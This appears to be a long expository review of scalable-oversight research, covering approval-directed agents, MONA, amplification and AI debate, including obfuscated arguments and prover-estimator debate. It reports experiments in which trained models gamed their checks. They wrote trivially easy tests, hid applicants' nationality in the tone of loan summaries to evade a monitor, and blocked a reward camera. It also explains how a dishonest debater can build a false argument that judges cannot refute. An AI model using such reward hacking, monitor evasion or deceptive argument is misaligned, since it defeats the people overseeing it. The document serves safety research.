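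Imitation can also go wrong when the assisted human is much more capable than the model. A commenter on *Synthesizing amplification and debate* points out that rewarding an imperfect imitator for similarity doesn't necessarily encourage the right behaviour. For example, a weak chess player might copy a grandmaster's sacrifice but be unable to find the moves that justify it. A similarity score would reward the sacrifice, but a good coach would prefer a modest move that the player knows how to follow up.

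Developers could instead restrict the answers a model can offer for approval, for example to sentences from a library that people wrote in advance, or to a single direct quotation from a human-written text. This leaves the model fewer ways to mislead, but it could still mislead with a genuine quotation. It could quote a contract clause that fixes prices for the first year and leave out the clause that lets them change afterwards.

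Another suggestion is a sceptical judge who quickly rejects anything they don't understand, backed by a model of that judge which discards any answer unlike those it saw in training. This should lower the false acceptance rate, but it would also reject true answers that are hard to follow, which may be the ones the company wanted an AI system for. The judge's acceptance becomes better evidence only if scepticism removes a larger share of false answers than of true ones. The suggestion is only a sketch, and its proposer acknowledged that it might fail in some obvious way.

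In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger proposes combining the training signals from the two methods. Two copies of Amp(M) debate a question, and training rewards the winner while also teaching M to copy the assisted human's answers. Developers can gradually reduce the weight of the debate reward to zero, so that HCH remains the target of training. Hubinger doubts that anyone knows what perfect debaters would do, and this plan uses debate to help the model learn without making it the target.

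### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Training for approval grew out of an earlier proposal about how an AI system should choose its actions. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A chess program built this way would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. It chooses well only when both Arthur and Hugh can see that a move is good.

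Christiano suggests raising that limit by giving Hugh more time, powerful computers and assistants, including help from Arthur in overseeing a more capable successor. Amplification develops this last suggestion. Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act carelessly too, but would have no hostile goal of its own. People would soon notice the mistake unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed it.

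Christiano also saw that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he didn't understand, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. He proposed applying approval inside the agent as well. Arthur would perform each step of its reasoning only if Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a step that looked for ways to fool him. This works only if Hugh can recognise such a step.

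Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, discusses a closely related distinction from Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get a high rating later can succeed by deceiving the rater. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by what the rater thinks of them now, a plan to deceive the rater scores badly. The manager might be delighted tomorrow with a tidy but incomplete list, yet would reject the plan to produce it if asked today.

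No person could review the millions of plans that an agent considers, so the agent would need a learned substitute for the person. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgements differ from the real person's, and how it should rate a technical plan that the person wouldn't understand. He is sceptical of amplification's answers and doesn't claim to have answers of his own, but he thinks human pride shows that the idea can work in a mind. Someone who admires an honest person may refuse to win that person's praise by deception, because they can imagine the person's disgust at the plan.

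Researchers at Google DeepMind turned approval of individual actions into a training method that they could test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything it leads to. An agent can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step that lets it collect an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on:

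immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. An agent trained this way can learn to plan ahead, but only along paths whose value the overseer can see in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, so its code passed them easily but was often wrong. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate high-quality tests.

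The second setting was a simulated loan application. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. For a Welsh applicant, whom the model should accept, it described an income barely above expenses as a sign of low debt. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that there was very little disposable income. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

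The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

The loan task also showed that the source of the approval matters a great deal. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval for that summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because the fixed copy picked up on the tone and made more "correct" decisions. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. MONA therefore gives up some evidence about results and relies more on the overseer's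 judgement.

A more capable overseer could bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will work. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Amplification may carry the same risk because the overseer always relies on helpers, who may answer the question correctly and still leave out the fact that would have changed the overseer's mind.

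None of these experiments had a human judge for the agent to persuade. Approval came from a language model's check of the tests, from the nationality monitor, and, in the grid, from a calculation based on the desired behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that calculation with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training in the grid | Exploited the camera | Did the intended task |
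|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results released by Google DeepMind, and the third comes from a much shorter run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails the task has little opportunity to cheat. The zero in the third row may mean that learned approval is safe, or only that it taught the agent very little.

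MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to set up future rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action first may help the rater understand it, but can also make such manipulation more likely. MONA can't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, because a single flattering reply is enough to earn the reward.

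Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other forms of oversight and making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. But smaller steps also mean more steps, each of which could contain a harmful mistake that the overseer approves. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Dividing each step into ten smaller ones lowers that total only if the chance per step falls below about 0.5%.

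## Why might an opponent make a judge's verdict trustworthy?

Debate rewards one AI system for exposing another's errors. None of the models that helped the manager check a contract had this incentive.

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both benefit from ignoring each other's errors.

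Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AI systems did to reach superhuman strength at Go. The model's opponent starts out as weak as the model and improves along with it. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

The rules differ from those of a school debating contest. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both can give the same answer if they think it is best. A debater also needs to find only one flaw, so if Alice makes ten claims, Bob can let nine pass and win by showing that the tenth is false. But a debater can't abandon a losing position for a new one. In the holiday example, if Bob answers "Alaska" with "Bali" and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Alice should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

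Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, they expect the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and they hope training will find that strategy.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate with a handwritten-digit classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels from an image, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

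In these games, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit looked most promising, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The agents weren't trained to debate. They chose each pixel by searching thousands of possible continuations, and they could consult the classifier during the search but couldn't lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest agent had the advantage because an image usually contains more pixels that point to the right digit than pixels that point convincingly to a wrong one, but nobody knows whether the same is true of arguments in words.

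### Adding eight numbers

A simple sum shows how an opponent can help a judge who couldn't do the task alone. Suppose the judge can add two numbers but can't cope with a longer list. The question is what these eight numbers add up to:

3, 8, 5, 6, 9, 2, 7, 4

The right answer is 44, but Alice says 46. The rules require Alice to support this by giving a total for each half of the list. Alice says the first four numbers come to 22 and the last four to 24. The judge adds these and gets 46, so the claims are consistent. But at least one of the two half totals must be wrong, because correct ones would add up to 44.

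Bob can add, so he knows that the last four numbers total 22, and he challenges Alice's claim that they total 24. Alice now has to split the 24, and says that 9 and 2 make 11 while 7 and 4 make 13. The judge again confirms that 11 and 13 make 24, but because the true total is 22, one of Alice's two sums must be false. Bob challenges the second. The judge adds 7 and 4, gets 11, and Alice loses.

If Alice had put the error in a different pair, Bob would have picked the halves that led to it. If Alice had said 44 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and the judge would have found nothing wrong. So Alice does best by giving the right total. The judge needed only three additions, while adding up the whole list takes seven. Doubling the length of the list adds only one more for the judge, so 20 additions are enough for a list of about a million numbers.

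Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice gives the count for each half of the range, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

When Alice is right, the judge sees very little of the evidence. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why this can be enough. One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flaw. If the claim where the search ends is sound, the judge can be confident that the rest are too.

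### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues generalized this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer always has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Deciding whether a large sudoku grid can be completed is an example, since a filled-in grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find.

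PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A list of winning moves doesn't prove that the player can, because the plan has to cover every reply the opponent could make. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

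A judge who looks at one AI system's answer and the evidence for it can settle problems in NP. If a second system, Bob, argues against the first, Alice, then Alice needs an opening statement and an answer to every reply Bob could make, at each turn, until the judge is convinced. A forced win in a board game has the same structure. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a quick judging procedure under which debate produces the right answer if both debaters play optimally, meaning that each has found the best possible strategy for winning.

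The proof assumes that the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, and follows whatever procedure the problem requires. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that a person who knows the debaters played optimally can trust the answer but can't verify it. If we count only the answers that the judge could verify, debate reaches only NP. The same post proves that approval-based amplification also reaches PSPACE, using a person who rates an answer only by how close it is to one they have worked out with the model's help. The manager was in danger of breaking this rule after reading the model's persuasive note about inflation. So a method can reach PSPACE in theory and still be easy to game in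 practice.

A commenter on the post adds that complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets longer, but people have limited time. A person can solve a very small example of a hard problem in NP but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication belongs to an easier class.

### Why an honest opinion can be the wrong verdict

The proof lets us choose the judge's procedure. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that the obvious procedure, voting for whichever answer seems more likely to be true, would give the debaters poor incentives, even in the sum example.

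A judge who finds that 7 and 4 don't make 13 has learned that Alice made a false claim about one pair. Her total could still be right if an opposite error elsewhere cancels this one, and nothing has shown that Bob's total is right. A judge who distrusts both debaters can't work out the total, because they can check a few additions but not the many other claims.

A judge who trusts the debaters causes a different problem. Suppose training has worked and Alice, who answers first, is nearly always right. The judge then has good reason to believe Alice from the start and to assume that Bob's objections are false. If Bob catches Alice in a false claim, the judge may reasonably dismiss it as a slip that doesn't affect the answer, so Alice no longer has much reason to be right.

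Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. Alice could then say "46" and refuse to split the sum into halves. The judge can't add eight numbers, so nobody can show the judge that 46 is false, and any further claim would give Bob something to attack. If Bob says "44" and offers two halves, he takes the risk of being caught in a falsehood.

Christiano's answer was to tell the judge what to infer when a debater doesn't challenge a claim. Each debate has a limited number of steps. If a debater challenges a claim, the rest of the debate is about that claim alone, and whoever wins that part wins the whole debate. If nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate one step shorter. When no steps are left, the judge makes a best guess.

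Under this rule, Alice can't win by refusing to explain. Bob says the total is 44 and each half is 22. If Alice challenges neither half, the judge treats both as correct, adds them, and gets 44. If Alice challenges one, Bob splits it correctly and wins.

The judge's trust builds up from the smallest claims. A judge can check the sum of two numbers directly. If Alice gives totals for two pairs and Bob challenges neither, the judge can believe both, because Bob could have won by challenging a false one. The judge can then add the two totals to check Alice's total for all four numbers, and the same reasoning works for eight.

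Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors. Even after training, if neither debater challenges a claim, the judge can infer only that neither expected to gain much from doing so. He said the open research question was how much a judge should infer about a claim if it would survive a debate of a given length.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the rules they based on this idea for human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the final round decides the whole debate. If the debate ends early because neither debater has challenged an objection, the judge must assume that each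 conceded objection was probably valid and that the remaining claims have no obvious objections.

They adopted these rules because free discussion had let the dishonest debater evade questions. One honest debater asked whether a melting iceberg would still leave the water level unchanged if its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and the debaters tended to repeat their most appealing points.

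Even with strict rules, a debater can exploit ambiguous words. Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each defence works only because Alice counts 5 in both ranges.

Barnes and colleagues addressed this by adding cross-examination. Bob can question separate copies of Alice that can't communicate. One copy has to say whether the first range includes 5, without knowing what another copy has said about the second range. If their answers conflict, Bob can show the judge both answers. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for any judge to read.

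### The opponent's share of the evidence

A judge who checks one pair and finds it correct learns almost nothing from the pair itself about the other six numbers. The judge accepts Alice's total because Bob chose that pair, wanted to win, and could have found an incorrect pair if there were one. If Bob can't add, or gains nothing by winning, the judge may see the same debate but learn very little from it. How well the verdict supports the claim therefore depends on the debaters' incentives and abilities as well as on what the judge understands.

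Even if the judge never makes a mistake and an honest Alice always wins, the verdict still depends on Bob. Suppose a dishonest Alice gives a false total and puts the error in only one half at each split. If Bob picks the half without the error even once, all of Alice's later claims can be true and the judge will accept the false total.

| How often Bob picks the false half | False totals accepted, 8 numbers | Likelihood ratio | False totals accepted, about a million numbers | Likelihood ratio |
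|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0% | Unlimited | 0% | Unlimited |
| 99% of the time | 2% | 50 | 17% | 5.8 |
| 95% of the time | 10% | 10 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Half the time (guessing) | 75% | 1.3 | Over 99.99% | 1.0 |

Bob has to choose correctly twice when the list has eight numbers and 19 times when it has a million. An opponent who chooses correctly 95% of the time makes the verdict fairly good evidence when the list is short, but adds little when it is long. The judge makes no mistakes in any row, so testing the judge would not reveal the problem.

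Using two copies of the same model helps keep the debaters evenly matched, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay good at finding errors. Irving and colleagues describe how training could fall into a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, have few lies left to practise on, and forget how to spot them. One then starts lying again and wins for a while.

Rewarding both debaters whenever both appear honest can also backfire, because they could agree on a consistent false story and share the reward. Irving and colleagues therefore keep the game zero-sum, although they admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous.

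Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt these assumptions enough to look for methods without an opponent. They object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. In one of their alternatives, a single AI system proves to a checker that it has done a long task correctly, and the checker verifies a small sample of the human judgements involved. This works for tasks whose result would stay the same if a small share of those judgements were wrong. It wouldn't work for our sum, where one wrong number changes the total.

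### When the most persuasive answer is accurate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model called feature debate to find out for which questions debate favours the truth when both debaters play as well as possible. A situation consists of many separate facts, or features, and the right answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a drug works, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. They can't lie about a feature. At the end, the judge forms a belief, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

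The judge knows how common each combination of features is and applies Bayes' rule correctly. But the judge ignores why the debater chose to reveal each feature, just as the buyer ignored how the clever arguer had picked the signs on the box.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. The honest debater can then lay out the full case whatever the opponent does. If there is even one more relevant feature than a debater can reveal, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

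Suppose a drug works only if four things happen in the body, and the judge knows that each of them happens with one drug in ten, independently of the others. All four happen with this drug. Each debater has three turns. The honest debater reveals three of the four facts, while the opponent talks about the colour of the pill. The judge now thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug works. The most persuasive answer is therefore 10%, although everything the judge heard was true and the drug does work. With one more turn, the honest debater would have brought the judge to 100%.

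Other questions make the judge's opinion swing back and forth. For example, suppose a light has many switches, and pressing any of them turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. The light was off at first, and the judge believes that people rarely press the switches. One debater reveals that someone has pressed a switch, and the judge becomes nearly certain that the light is on. The other reveals a second press, and the judge becomes nearly certain that it is off. If enough switches have been pressed, the debater who speaks last wins.

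A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's time. It might reveal an unlikely problem with the drug, knowing that an equally unlikely fact cancels it out. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain that fact, or several turns if the explanation is complicated.

Debate works better on questions where the pieces of evidence are independent, because each piece multiplies the judge's odds by its own likelihood ratio. Both debaters present their strongest evidence first, and speaking last brings no advantage. The verdict can still be wrong if the debate ends too soon. Suppose the true side has ten pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and the false side has two with a ratio of 5 each. A judge who starts from even odds and hears all the evidence would give the true answer a probability of about 98%. If each side can present only two pieces, the judge would give it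 about 14%.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Developers can rerun a debate with the debaters speaking in the opposite order. If the order strongly affects who wins, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The test doesn't catch every failure, since the judge in the drug example ends up at 10% whoever speaks first.

The model leaves out claims about several numbers at once, which made the sum debate so short. If the debaters could only reveal single numbers, Alice would need eight turns to prove the total. When she makes a claim about a whole half of the list, Bob can look for the error, and the judge doesn't have to check most of the numbers. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to whether debate works.

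### When the debaters have limited computing power

In Irving and colleagues' proof, Bob has unlimited computing power to find the false half. He doesn't need it for a sum, which he can easily add up. On other problems, finding the error could take far more work than Alice needed to create it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, while using only a little more computation than the task itself takes. The number of questions the judge has to answer doesn't grow with the length of the task.

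In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the work. Bob repeats the steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A human judge might read only a few sentences of an AI-written contract, however long it is. Bob doesn't need any special insight to find the error, because he can repeat every step.

Human judgements aren't as definite as sums, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow people to disagree. In their example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its method. In the debate, Alice leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. The proof guarantees that the honest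 side wins at least 60% of the time, and developers can make the result more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

This version requires the result to be fairly stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number K. If every human judgement became at most one percentage point more or less likely to be "yes", the probability of a final "yes" would change by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. Even if K were 1, people would have to judge a disputed step millions of times, given the constants in the published procedure.

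The proof has other conditions that may be hard to meet:

- It must be possible for people to check all of the written reasoning, given enough time.
- The debaters must be able to predict very accurately what people would say about any step.
- In the version for uncertain judgements, Alice and Bob must be able to question separate copies of each other.
- People's typical judgement of a step counts as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some steps, as biased judges would be.

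If people couldn't check the full reasoning even in principle, a dishonest debater might be able to write an obfuscated argument, one containing an error that the opponent can't locate.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a method for cases where Bob can't tell which claim is false. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 are sound and support it. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she is wrong about.

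Alice may have to defend the chosen paper with another set of claims, and then defend one of those claims with a further set. If Bob has a one in four chance of succeeding at each of three levels, a single debate exposes a false answer on average only once in 64 times. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise the chance of catching it to 95%, which is still far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on the same argument if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

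Random choice fails if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, because a single false claim is then enough to change the result. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. This rules out many false arguments that Bob would be unlikely to catch, but it also rules out true ones. For example, Alice loses by saying that 50 papers support the assumption even if exactly 50 do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) accepts the same limitation in an earlier method, which can't tell true arguments from false ones when they are this sensitive to errors.

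## Can a false argument survive every objection?

Suppose a judge who has never studied physics must decide whether the water level in a glass changes when a floating ice cube melts. One debater says the level will rise, because part of the ice was above the surface. The other says it will stay the same, but needs several claims to explain why. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, and melting doesn't change that weight. The meltwater therefore exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface.

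Irving and colleagues expected lying to be hard partly because an opponent needs to find only one flaw. Here that works against the honest debater, who has more claims to defend. If an honest explanation takes eight claims, and the liar has an independent 5% chance of making each one look doubtful, the liar will succeed with at least one in about a third of debates.

Hubinger thinks false claims can be much easier to argue for than true ones. They may give an opponent fewer points to attack or have more rhetorical force, and an argument can be wrong in many subtle ways and still persuade people. He doesn't think anyone knows whether people who heard the best arguments on both sides would reach the right conclusion, or whether some false arguments are so persuasive that no counterargument would change their minds.

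Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that better rules could deal with some of this. The debaters could separately debate whether a claim relies on a dubious persuasive tactic, monitors could watch for anything suspicious, and developers could ban some kinds of rhetoric. But these rules don't help when a false argument looks just like a sound one.

### An error that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build a false argument that survives every objection. The debater argues for a false claim in many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the wrong step.

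Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't look for its factors.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, then picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell which side to challenge could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

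In the sum debate, Bob could find the false half by adding it up, but here the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error. If the dishonest debater chooses each split so that the error is equally likely to be on either side, the honest debater will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million debates.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere but is too long to search. Either way, the judge hears one debater say that a step is right and the other say that it has a small chance of being wrong. When the judge checks steps, all of them will be right in the honest argument and almost all of them will be right in the obfuscated one.

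Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the obfuscated one contains a single error. The judge checks some steps at random and finds nothing wrong.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding no error if the argument is sound | Chance if it is obfuscated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 1.001 |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 950 | 100% | 5% | 20 |

The judge would have to check nearly the whole argument to get good evidence that it is sound. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that much doesn't need a clever debate. The debaters could instead write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

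Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause much trouble. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number. If the opponent can't find a mistake, that is evidence that there isn't one. But they expect that many obfuscated arguments on practical subjects offer no such evidence. Even mathematicians have sometimes believed flawed proofs for years.

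### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. They choose another claim, A, that seems as likely to be true as false. They then argue that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the "if" statement here is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Either way, exactly one of the debater's two steps is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can support each step with another pair of claims, built in the same way around a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one of them is false.

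The version for ordinary language is looser. The debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that the answer is easy to defend.

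### The physics trials

Barnes and Christiano used physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs melt. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

For every physics problem they studied, Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could construct an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. They saw no easier way to find the flaws than going through every step.

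Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. The researchers wrote out parts of two, and each had around 30 steps before it was half finished. On the steps simple enough for a judge to settle, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

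This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes told Filan that the team had written some of these arguments, looked them over and decided that a practised debater could probably produce them in general, but hadn't established this with a robust experiment. It was less clear that the tactic helped in debates without strict rules, because dishonest debaters already had easier ways to confuse matters.

An expert may sense that an obfuscated argument is odd. Barnes might be suspicious of a complicated argument in mechanics, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like. A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. A reply pointed out that the expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such experience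 is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem either. Questioning separate copies of a debater exposes the use of a phrase in two senses, such as "the iceberg" with and without the air bubble inside it. (Humans can't be copied, so one version of the rules had a teammate answer after reading only the earlier part of the debate.) But a debater can make an obfuscated argument while using every word consistently. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is, so each copy can truthfully say that its own step is probably right, which leaves no contradiction to show the judge.

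Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result avoids this difficulty because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited power, we can essentially trust only what they could verify with that power. The corresponding complexity class is MA, which is like NP except that the checker may also use random numbers.

That leaves out much of what an AI system might know. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model could claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule performed on each example, so neither knows which claim to challenge.

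Amplification has the same weakness. The manager might split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably and get a wrong result. That result could look just like one from a good split, and the manager might have to unpack the whole tree of answers to tell them apart.

### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a possible remedy. Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the error. Alice tries to show that his estimates are wrong.

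1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Software randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would then be true.
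5. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named. She loses points if it differs in the opposite direction.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
7. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the software compares this judgement with Bob's probability.

The score for each round is:

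Alice's points = weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

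Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors. She divides the range that must contain its smaller factor into ten parts, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that each part contains no factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one part does, so he gives her main claim a probability of zero. He gives each of her ten smaller claims a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent.

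Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Suppose, for brevity, that the judge can check that part directly. Nine times out of ten it is empty and Alice gains 0.1 points, before weighting. The tenth time she loses 0.9, so she averages zero. She would also average zero if she always said "too high". She could come out ahead only if she knew where the factor was, and Bob has beaten her even though he doesn't know where it is either.

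Now suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a low probability, which she challenges as too low. If Bob gives the subclaims accurate probabilities, those will contradict his first estimate, and Alice gains points. If he underestimates a subclaim to stay consistent, she can challenge that one next. Eventually, the human judge will settle a claim that Bob has underestimated. Each round counts for more than the last, so the points Alice wins when she exposes Bob's error outweigh any she lost earlier.

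### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob could avoid refutation by splitting a large error into many small ones. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is wrong but he can't tell which, so he gives each step a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability of zero. His estimates are consistent, and his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them.

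An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument with one wrong step. Prover-estimator debate can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both.

For Alice to win with a true claim, her argument must therefore be stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

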